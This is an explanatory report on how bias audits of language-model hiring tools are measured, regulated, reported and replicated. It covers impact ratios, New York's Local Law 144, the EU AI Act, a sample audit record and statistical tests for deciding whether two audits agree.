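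The main figure in the summary is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of Black applicants and 40% of White applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. When a tool produces scores instead of decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, but under the "four-fifths rule", US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of adverse impact.

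A ratio and a difference in percentage points can give very different impressions of the same results, as these invented rates show.

| Selection rates | Impact ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 40% | 0.75 | 10 points |
| 3% and 4% | 0.75 | 1 point |
| 90% and 99% | 0.91 | 9 points |
| 49% and 50% | 0.98 | 1 point |

The last row shows the smallest gap that matters in the running example, and its ratio is far above 0.8. The ratio is more informative when an employer selects very few people, because a one-point gap then removes a large share of one group's chances. At high selection rates, the ratio can make a large gap look harmless. In the third row, selection rates of 90% and 99% give a ratio of 0.91, even though one group is rejected 10% of the time and the other 1%.

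The summary also has to state the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, and the selection rates by sex, by race and by combinations of the two. It does not have to include:

- **Uncertainty.** With 100 applicants in each group, a ratio of 0.75 has a 95% interval from about 0.51 to 1.10. With 10,000 independent applicants in each group, the interval is about 0.72 to 0.78. The published ratio looks the same in both cases.
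- **The configuration.** If the tool relies on a language model, readers may not learn the model identifier, the prompt or the settings, so they cannot tell whether the audit still describes the tool in use.
- **Other groups.** The audit does not cover age or disability, and the auditor may leave out ratios for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.
- **Separate positions.** Auditors can combine data from several jobs or employers. In the vendor records that Bommasani and colleagues studied, combining positions hid the adverse impact.

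A more basic limitation is that the ratio is normally calculated from real applicants' data, so it cannot separate bias from differences in qualifications. The law allows test data only when there is too little historical data, so a correspondence experiment would usually supplement the required audit rather than replace it. An employer who published both would show readers how selection rates differ in practice and whether changing only an applicant's name changes the model's decision.

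### Evidence on compliance

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used an automated tool, and others may have decided that theirs did not count because a person made the final decision. The law does not require employers to publish that reasoning, so an outsider cannot tell an employer that has no duty to publish from one that is ignoring its duty. The paper's title refers to this situation.

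Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been mostly even-handed by this measure, but employers with worse results also had a reason to decide that the law did not apply to them. Published audits are therefore a poor basis for estimating how biased hiring tools are.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it reviewed. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Few applicants are likely to complain about a tool when the employer has not told them it exists.

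*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, was similarly negative. It found that the law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, and that auditors had difficulty getting data. Employers, vendors and auditors had therefore largely decided among themselves what the law meant.

This evidence covers one city, mostly in the law's early years, but it is enough to show that requiring a format does not produce disclosure when employers can privately decide whether the requirement applies to them. It does not show that the format is too difficult, since a selection rate is one of the easiest statistics to calculate.

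### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires much more documentation than New York's law but makes less of it public. Systems used to recruit or select workers count as high-risk under the Act. Their providers will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and keep technical documentation that covers potentially discriminatory effects, with dated and signed test reports. They will also have to give employers instructions that describe, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups. Employers will have to tell applicants that they are using such a system.

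Regulators can demand the technical documentation, but the public has no general right to see it. A public database will list high-risk systems with basic information about each one. An outside researcher could learn from it that a hiring tool exists, which is often impossible in New York, but not how the tool's results differ between two groups.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, existing laws on discrimination and data protection still apply to employers, but the AI Act's documentation rules for hiring tools do not.

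Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office. Where applicable, this must include a description of how they looked for identifiable biases in their data. That description doesn't show how the finished model treats people.

For the most capable models, Article 55 also requires evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Network notes that the voluntary code of practice for these models calls for evaluations to be reproducible and to have both internal validity (the test's design supports its conclusion) and external validity (the conclusion holds outside the test). These are the right criteria for a bias audit too, but they appear in the code's chapter on systemic risks, as does its protection for independent evaluators.

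### The United States

Federal guidance on bias is under revision. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, lists fairness, with harmful bias managed, among the characteristics of a trustworthy system. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from it. A March presentation by NIST (2026) listed the revised framework as upcoming work, and by August NIST's website described it as in progress.

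The instruction does not mention harmful bias by name, so the revised framework may keep some of its material on the subject. An auditor who cites the framework should give the version number. The change has no direct legal effect on employers, because the framework never required anyone to run or publish an audit.

Federal attention has moved towards political slant. The Action Plan calls for published evaluations of whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. A December 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and to obtain documents such as a model card from the vendor. The memorandum is a kind of disclosure rule, but it benefits the purchasing agency and covers the viewpoints a model expresses rather than its treatment of job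 applicants.

Other federal orders make it harder to enforce rules based on unequal outcomes. An April 2025 order directed agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which challenge practices that disadvantage a group and don't require proof of intent. A December 2025 order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Neither order repealed a state law or Local Law 144, and workers can still sue employers and vendors, as the Workday case shows.

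The state rules that took effect most recently treat audits in different ways:

- **Illinois.** Since January 2026, employers have to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, and must not use it in a way that has a discriminatory effect. They do not have to publish an audit.
- **Texas.** A law that took effect on the same day bans AI systems that someone develops or deploys with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact is not enough on its own to prove intent, so a contrast from an audit would be only part of a case.
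- **California.** Under employment regulations in force since October 2025, employers have to keep data from automated decisions for four years. Whether an employer tested for bias, and how well, can count as evidence in a discrimination case.

California's approach gives employers a reason to run a good audit, because a recent and thorough one may help them in court. They have less reason to publish the results, and may prefer to keep them private if the audit finds a gap. Colorado's broader 2024 law included impact assessments, but the legislature postponed it in 2025, a few months before it was due to take effect.

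### One binding format or separate standards

The best argument for a binding format is that voluntary reporting has not worked. Providers' reports on bias averaged less than a vague mention, and an interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". A single format would also make audits easier to compare. If every auditor reported the same kinds of settings, readers could at least tell whether two different contrasts for the same model came from the same configuration.

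The argument for separate standards is that the important facts depend on how the model is used. A hiring audit compares selection rates, whereas a pain management audit compares pain ratings and drug doses and needs a clinician to judge how large a difference is harmful. NIST (2026) takes this view in TEVV-Athlon, its framework for testing AI systems, which lets evaluators adapt the method to each application because requirements vary widely.

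A regulator for one field may also be better able to check compliance. The OCC (2026), which supervises US national banks, has given its examiners a framework for reviewing how banks use what it calls "super intelligence", including in credit decisions. The framework covers testing, documentation, independent challenge and reporting. Examiners can ask a bank for its records, so a missing audit is harder to hide from them than from someone searching employers' websites. However, their findings may never reach the public.

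Binding formats carry other risks. Reuel and colleagues warn that new requirements could burden small developers disproportionately and encourage superficial compliance. A law can also keep a poor measure in use for years. If every audit had to report only an impact ratio, auditors would have little reason to run the correspondence experiments that show whether the model itself responds to race.

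These arguments conflict less if only a few items are mandatory. The model identifier, configuration, dates, groups, number of cases and source of funding mean the same thing in hiring and in medicine, so one rule could require them everywhere. Separate standards for each field could then set the outcomes, the groups to include and the smallest difference that matters. TRIPOD-LLM already combines common and optional items in this way, though only within medicine.

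The common part should require counts rather than a particular statistic. If the auditor in the running example publishes 4,900 yes answers out of 10,000 for Black-associated names and 5,000 out of 10,000 for White-associated names, a reader can calculate the impact ratio of 0.98 and the contrast of −1 percentage point. With counts for each of the 80 names, the reader could also check how much the result depends on a few of them. Publishing counts takes almost no extra work and lets later researchers use a better measure.

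Each disclosure duty should fall on whoever has the information. Only the provider knows exactly which model version and safety filters it served, only the employer knows how it used the model's answers, and only the auditor can explain how the test worked. Local Law 144 places almost all of these duties on the employer, who may have bought the tool from a vendor and know little about the model inside it.

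New York's experience also suggests requiring employers above a certain size to declare each year whether they use a tool that the law covers and, if they use one they consider exempt, to explain why. Failing to file a declaration would then be a clear violation, and a regulator could check a sample of the declarations. This would probably improve compliance more than a longer audit summary would.

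Technical standards are the next opportunity to set such a format. NIST has published outlines of two possible standards, one on testing AI systems and one on documenting models and datasets, and plans to develop them for submission to standards organisations. These standards would be voluntary unless a law or contract required them. In Europe, the postponement gives regulators until December 2027 to decide what evidence of bias testing to expect from providers of hiring tools.

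## A report that another team can repeat

Another team can check an audit by recomputing its results from the saved answers, by sending the same prompts to the same model again, or by running the audit on another provider's model. Researchers don't agree on what to call these checks. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for getting the same results from the same data and code, and "replicability" for getting consistent results from new data. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) uses "replicability" for checks with the same data, code and model, and "reproducibility" for checks with the same model and new data. Stating what stayed the same is safer than relying on either word.

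| Check | What the other team needs | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute from the saved answers | Every answer with its model, name and résumé, the exclusion rules, and the analysis code with its software versions | The files or the code contain a mistake or a gap. The failure reveals nothing about the model. |
| Rerun on the same model | The exact prompts, the model identifier, the full configuration, and a model that is still available | The service changed, a setting is missing from the report, or chance explains the difference. |
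| Run on another provider's model | The prompts, parser and analysis, and a list of settings that the new model cannot match | The finding may not extend to that model. It may still be correct for the original one. |

### What happens when researchers try

Recomputing a report's numbers from saved measurements should be the easiest check, because it requires no calls to the model and still works after the provider retires it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models predict about their own behaviour, comes with saved measurements and scripts that regenerate its numbers offline. Those measurements are the study's reference, since providers' services change.

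Many studies do not share enough code or data for another team to try repeating them. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou et al., 2025) examined 85 papers on language models from two 2024 software engineering conferences. Thirty-five papers came without code or data, and another 15 had files too incomplete to use. Eighteen papers that used OpenAI models looked complete enough to try, but only five would run. The researchers repeated each of those five up to 30 times and could reproduce the results of only two, both in part.

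The largest discrepancy was in a study reporting that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of Python programs into other languages. Angermeir and colleagues' reruns gave between 46% and 55%. They had to pick a version of GPT-4 because the original paper did not specify one, so nobody can tell whether the published figure was wrong or the model was different.

Sixteen of the papers had a badge certifying that other researchers could reuse their files, but about a year later eight of those papers no longer met the badge's requirements. An easy alternative is to ask a colleague who did not work on the audit to recompute the main result on another computer, using only the files meant for publication.

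Some of this problem is older than language models. In the Center for Open Science's SCORE project, which reported its main results in 2026, researchers rechecked published claims in the social and behavioural sciences. Using the same data and analysis, they reproduced about half of the claims precisely and about three-quarters at least approximately.

Results also vary when a model is rerun. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera describe an experiment by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, who gave models the same labelling tasks repeatedly over several months. The labels varied enough to change which results were statistically significant in later analyses. Labels from a Llama model run on the researchers' own computer were the exception, varying less than those of the human coders.

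### The minimum audit record

The record below covers one of the five models in the running example. All its entries are illustrative.

| Field | Entry for Model 1 |
|---|---|
| Claim and primary test | Model 1 shortlists applicants with Black-associated names at a different rate from applicants with White-associated names. Test of the contrast against zero, with Holm's correction for five models. Smallest difference that matters: one point. Registered on 21 September 2026. |
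| Cues and cases | 40 Black-associated and 40 White-associated first names, half women's and half men's in each list, with surnames from one shared list. 250 invented résumés, each under all 80 names. |
| Exact prompts | Five wordings of the question, each used with 50 résumés. All 20,000 prompts are in one file, with a digital fingerprint. |
| Model requested and served | Requested: model-1-2026-08-15. Served: the same name in every response. Numeric precision: not disclosed. |
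| Configuration and dates | Provider's own API, no system prompt, temperature 0.7, reasoning off, limit of 20 output tokens. 5 to 14 October 2026, in random order. |
| Exclusions | Black-associated names: 32 refusals and 8 unreadable answers. White-associated names: 24 refusals and 6 unreadable answers. Counting refusals as no leaves the contrast at −2.4 points. |
| Labelling | None. A parser extracted yes or no, and a person checked 200 answers. |
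| Instability floor | 500 prompts per group, each run again once. Answers changed for 6.4% of Black-associated and 6.0% of White-associated names. |
| Estimates | Yes answers: 4,741 of 9,960 (47.6%) for Black-associated names and 4,985 of 9,970 (50.0%) for White-associated names. Contrast: −2.4 points, 95% interval −3.5 to −1.3, clustered by name and résumé. |
| Minimum detectable effect | 1.6 points |
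| Funding | University grant. The auditor paid for the calls through an ordinary account and has no ties to the provider. |
| Event that triggers a re-audit | A replacement, redirect or deprecation notice for Model 1, or a shift in the monthly repeat. 14 October 2027 at the latest. |

If the audit used free text, the labelling field would need to list the codebook, the number of annotators and any model judge's error rate for each group.

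At these rates, about 1,240 of the 20,000 answers would change in a rerun even if the model stayed the same. A team that did not know this instability floor might see 1,240 changed answers and conclude that the provider had altered the model.

A report should mark details that auditors could not determine as unknown. When Bolzoni and Capraro tested Microsoft Copilot, the product disclosed only that it was using a model from the GPT-5 family, so they reported only that. The file format by Batzner and colleagues likewise records a missing setting as missing instead of filling in a default. Their database never overwrites an accepted record, so corrections and conflicting runs remain visible. An auditor who finds a mistake after publication can similarly add a dated correction and leave the old figure in place.

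The dates of data collection matter most when something interrupts the work. Bolzoni and Capraro had collected 25 answers to each of two questions from Claude Fable 5, half of their total, when US export controls took the model offline in June 2026. After it returned, they collected the other half and compared the two. All 50 answers to one question were identical, and the two halves did not differ significantly for the other. With so few answers, they could have missed a small change, but readers can at least see where the break was.

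### Deciding whether two audits agree

Before comparing two results, a reader should check that the audits measured the same thing. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes its null result as "a statement about a task, not about the models", because the same model families show name bias in other tasks. So an audit that finds a gap in hiring does not contradict that result.

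Suppose two audits use the same task and rating scale. Audit A finds that a model rates Black applicants 0.09 points higher than White applicants, with a standard error of 0.020. Audit B finds a difference of 0.04 points, with a standard error of 0.023. Audit A's estimate is 4.5 standard errors from zero and clearly significant. Audit B's is 1.7 standard errors from zero and not significant at the usual 5% level.

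It is tempting to say that Audit B failed to replicate Audit A. Gelman (2005), in *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*, calls this a surprisingly common mistake, because nobody has tested the difference between the two estimates. The test is simple when the audits are independent:

z = (0.09 − 0.04) / √(0.020² + 0.023²) = 0.05 / 0.0305 ≈ 1.6

If the true gap were the same in both audits, a difference at least this large would occur about 10% of the time, so the audits do not clearly conflict. But this does not show that they agree, because the 95% interval for the difference, −0.01 to 0.11, includes values larger than the gap Audit A found.

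An equivalence test on the difference between the two audits' results, with a margin set in advance, is more useful. If the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within the margin, the audits agree. If the whole interval lies outside it, they disagree. Otherwise the comparison is undecided, a category the National Academies also recommend.

With a margin of 0.05 points, the example is undecided because the 90% interval runs from about 0.00 to 0.10. The audits were also too small for this margin. The interval extends 0.0501 points either way, so even two identical estimates would have narrowly failed to show agreement. *Bayesian Approaches to Designing Replication Studies* (2022) gives the general form of this limit. Audit A's error contributes 0.033 points to the interval, so no replication, however large, could show agreement with it to within 0.03 points.

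The same limit applies to the record for Model 1, whose standard error is about 0.56 percentage points. To show agreement to within one point, a second audit with new names and résumés would have to be nearly six times as large as the first, even if both produced the same estimate. Rerunning the original prompts is more efficient because the names and résumés stay the same, so the auditor can compare answers prompt by prompt and much of the variation cancels out.

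Auditors should choose the margin for a successful replication the same way they choose the smallest difference that matters, by its consequences rather than by how much results vary. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera suggest, as one possible rule, that a replication succeeds if it falls within two standard deviations of the original average. They also report three runs of one model that scored 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 on a labelling task. Two standard deviations of those scores are about 0.002, so a fourth run at 0.510 would fail, though hardly anyone would care about the difference. A very erratic model would pass almost any test of this kind, because the more its scores vary, the wider the margin becomes.

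The reruns by Angermeir and colleagues, who used 95% intervals without a margin, had both problems. One program for analysing log files counted as a failure because its published score of 0.881 was just below the rerun interval of 0.896 to 0.902. A detector of security flaws, with a published precision of 75.2%, counted as a success because the reruns ranged so widely, from 53% to 81%.

Choosing the criterion for a successful replication after seeing the results gives a team a lot of room to reach the answer it prefers. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, repeated tests of 274 published claims and judged the results by thirteen methods. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on the method.

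Null results need particular care because two small audits that both find nothing significant may seem to confirm each other. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) re-examines 15 pairs of null results from cancer biology. Eleven counted as successful replications when the only requirement was a second non-significant result, but fewer than half did under an equivalence test with realistic margins.

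### Summarising results from several providers

An average over providers can hide gaps in opposite directions. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, the simple average across 14 models is a gap of 0.58 percentage points in favour of Black names, but GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, favoured White names. The average also gives OpenAI four times the weight of xAI, because the audit included four OpenAI models and one from xAI.

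An average is less misleading when reported with a prediction interval, which estimates where the result for another, similar model would fall. For these data, the 95% prediction interval runs from about 3.0 points in favour of Black names to 1.8 points in favour of White names. Random error within each model accounts for less than 3% of the variation, so nearly all of it reflects real differences between models. The calculation treats the 14 models as a random sample from a larger population, which they are not, and one old model widens the interval considerably. The interval is still a better guide than the average alone for an employer choosing an untested model.

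Counting significant results is a poor substitute, because the count can depend on small choices. In the study by Bolzoni and Capraro, the gender gap in Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped being significant when they left out three pairs of control sentences, which raised its p-value from 0.034 to 0.070. Testing the difference between models is more informative. The calculation used for Audits A and B gives a z of about 4.6 for the difference between Mistral Small 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these two models do differ.

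A report should also give the overall level of the answers beside each contrast. In a second experiment, Bolzoni and Capraro asked whether it was acceptable to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Three models showed no gender gap, but two of them strongly disagreed every time and the third, DeepSeek V4-Flash, strongly agreed every time. A table that showed only the contrasts would make these models look the same.

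A ranking of providers would be harder to justify. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten tests of occupational gender bias on ten models. Eight of the tests detected bias, but their rankings of the models agreed no more than chance would predict (0.07 on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings).

The tests may have disagreed because the models were too similar to rank, so Guey and colleagues added six weaker ones. Several tests then became more internally consistent, but the tests still did not agree with one another, which suggests that they measure different things. Each test had only 12 to 40 questions, and the study could rule out strong agreement but not weak agreement.

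The summary for the running example should therefore list the models alphabetically, one per row, with each model's shortlisting rates, contrast and interval. A prediction interval would be very wide with only five models, so reporting the lowest and highest contrasts is enough.

### Releasing the test without spoiling it

Publishing every prompt makes an audit easy to check, but the prompts may then end up in the training data of later models. An audit with yes-or-no answers can instead publish the answers without the prompts. Other teams can recompute every estimate from a file that lists the model, name ID, group, résumé ID and answer for each call, but they would need the prompts to rerun the audit. Withholding the prompts doesn't work for free-text answers, because a recommendation letter, for example, repeats much of the résumé in its prompt.

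To protect the texts themselves, auditors have three main options:

- **Hold some items back.** Morla and colleagues do this with part of their test. The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot look for mistakes. Nobody could have spotted the misspelled "Micahel" in a name list that was never published.
- **Publish later.** LiveBench, a general test of language models, regularly adds new questions and delays the release of the newest ones. Until the release, readers have to trust the auditor.
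- **Control access.** PhysioNet, an archive of medical data, gives certain hospital records only to researchers who have completed training and signed an agreement. This takes staff time, but it may be the only option for an audit that uses real job applications.

The provider under audit still receives the items under all of these options, because every prompt goes through its API. The auditor should check whether the account's terms allow the provider to train on the items.

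In the running example, the auditor could publish all the coded answers and 200 of the résumés immediately. The auditor would share the other 50 with teams that agree to keep them private, and publish them once a new set was ready. Comparing a later model's gaps on the public and hidden résumés would give only a crude indication of whether it had been trained on the public set. With independent calls and a shortlisting rate of 50%, the comparison would reliably detect only differences of about five percentage points or more.

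### Questions for a reader judging an audit

1. Does the audit cover the model version, settings and task that you care about, and the finished product if you use one?
2. Did the auditor choose the main test and the smallest difference that matters before seeing the answers? Look for a dated registration.
3. How many different names and cases are there, as opposed to calls?
4. Apart from the cue, was everything the same for both groups?
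5. How many answers are missing from each group, and does the result change if refusals count as rejections?
6. How often does the model change its answer when nothing in the prompt has changed?
7. If the audit found no gap, how large a gap could it have missed?
8. If people or a model labelled the answers, how often were the labels wrong for each group?
9. How many other comparisons did the auditor run, and where are their results?
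10. Can you recompute the main figure from the published files? Even dividing the yes answers by the valid answers for each group is a worthwhile check.
11. Has the provider replaced or redirected the model since the audit?
12. Who paid, and could they have stopped the auditor from publishing?
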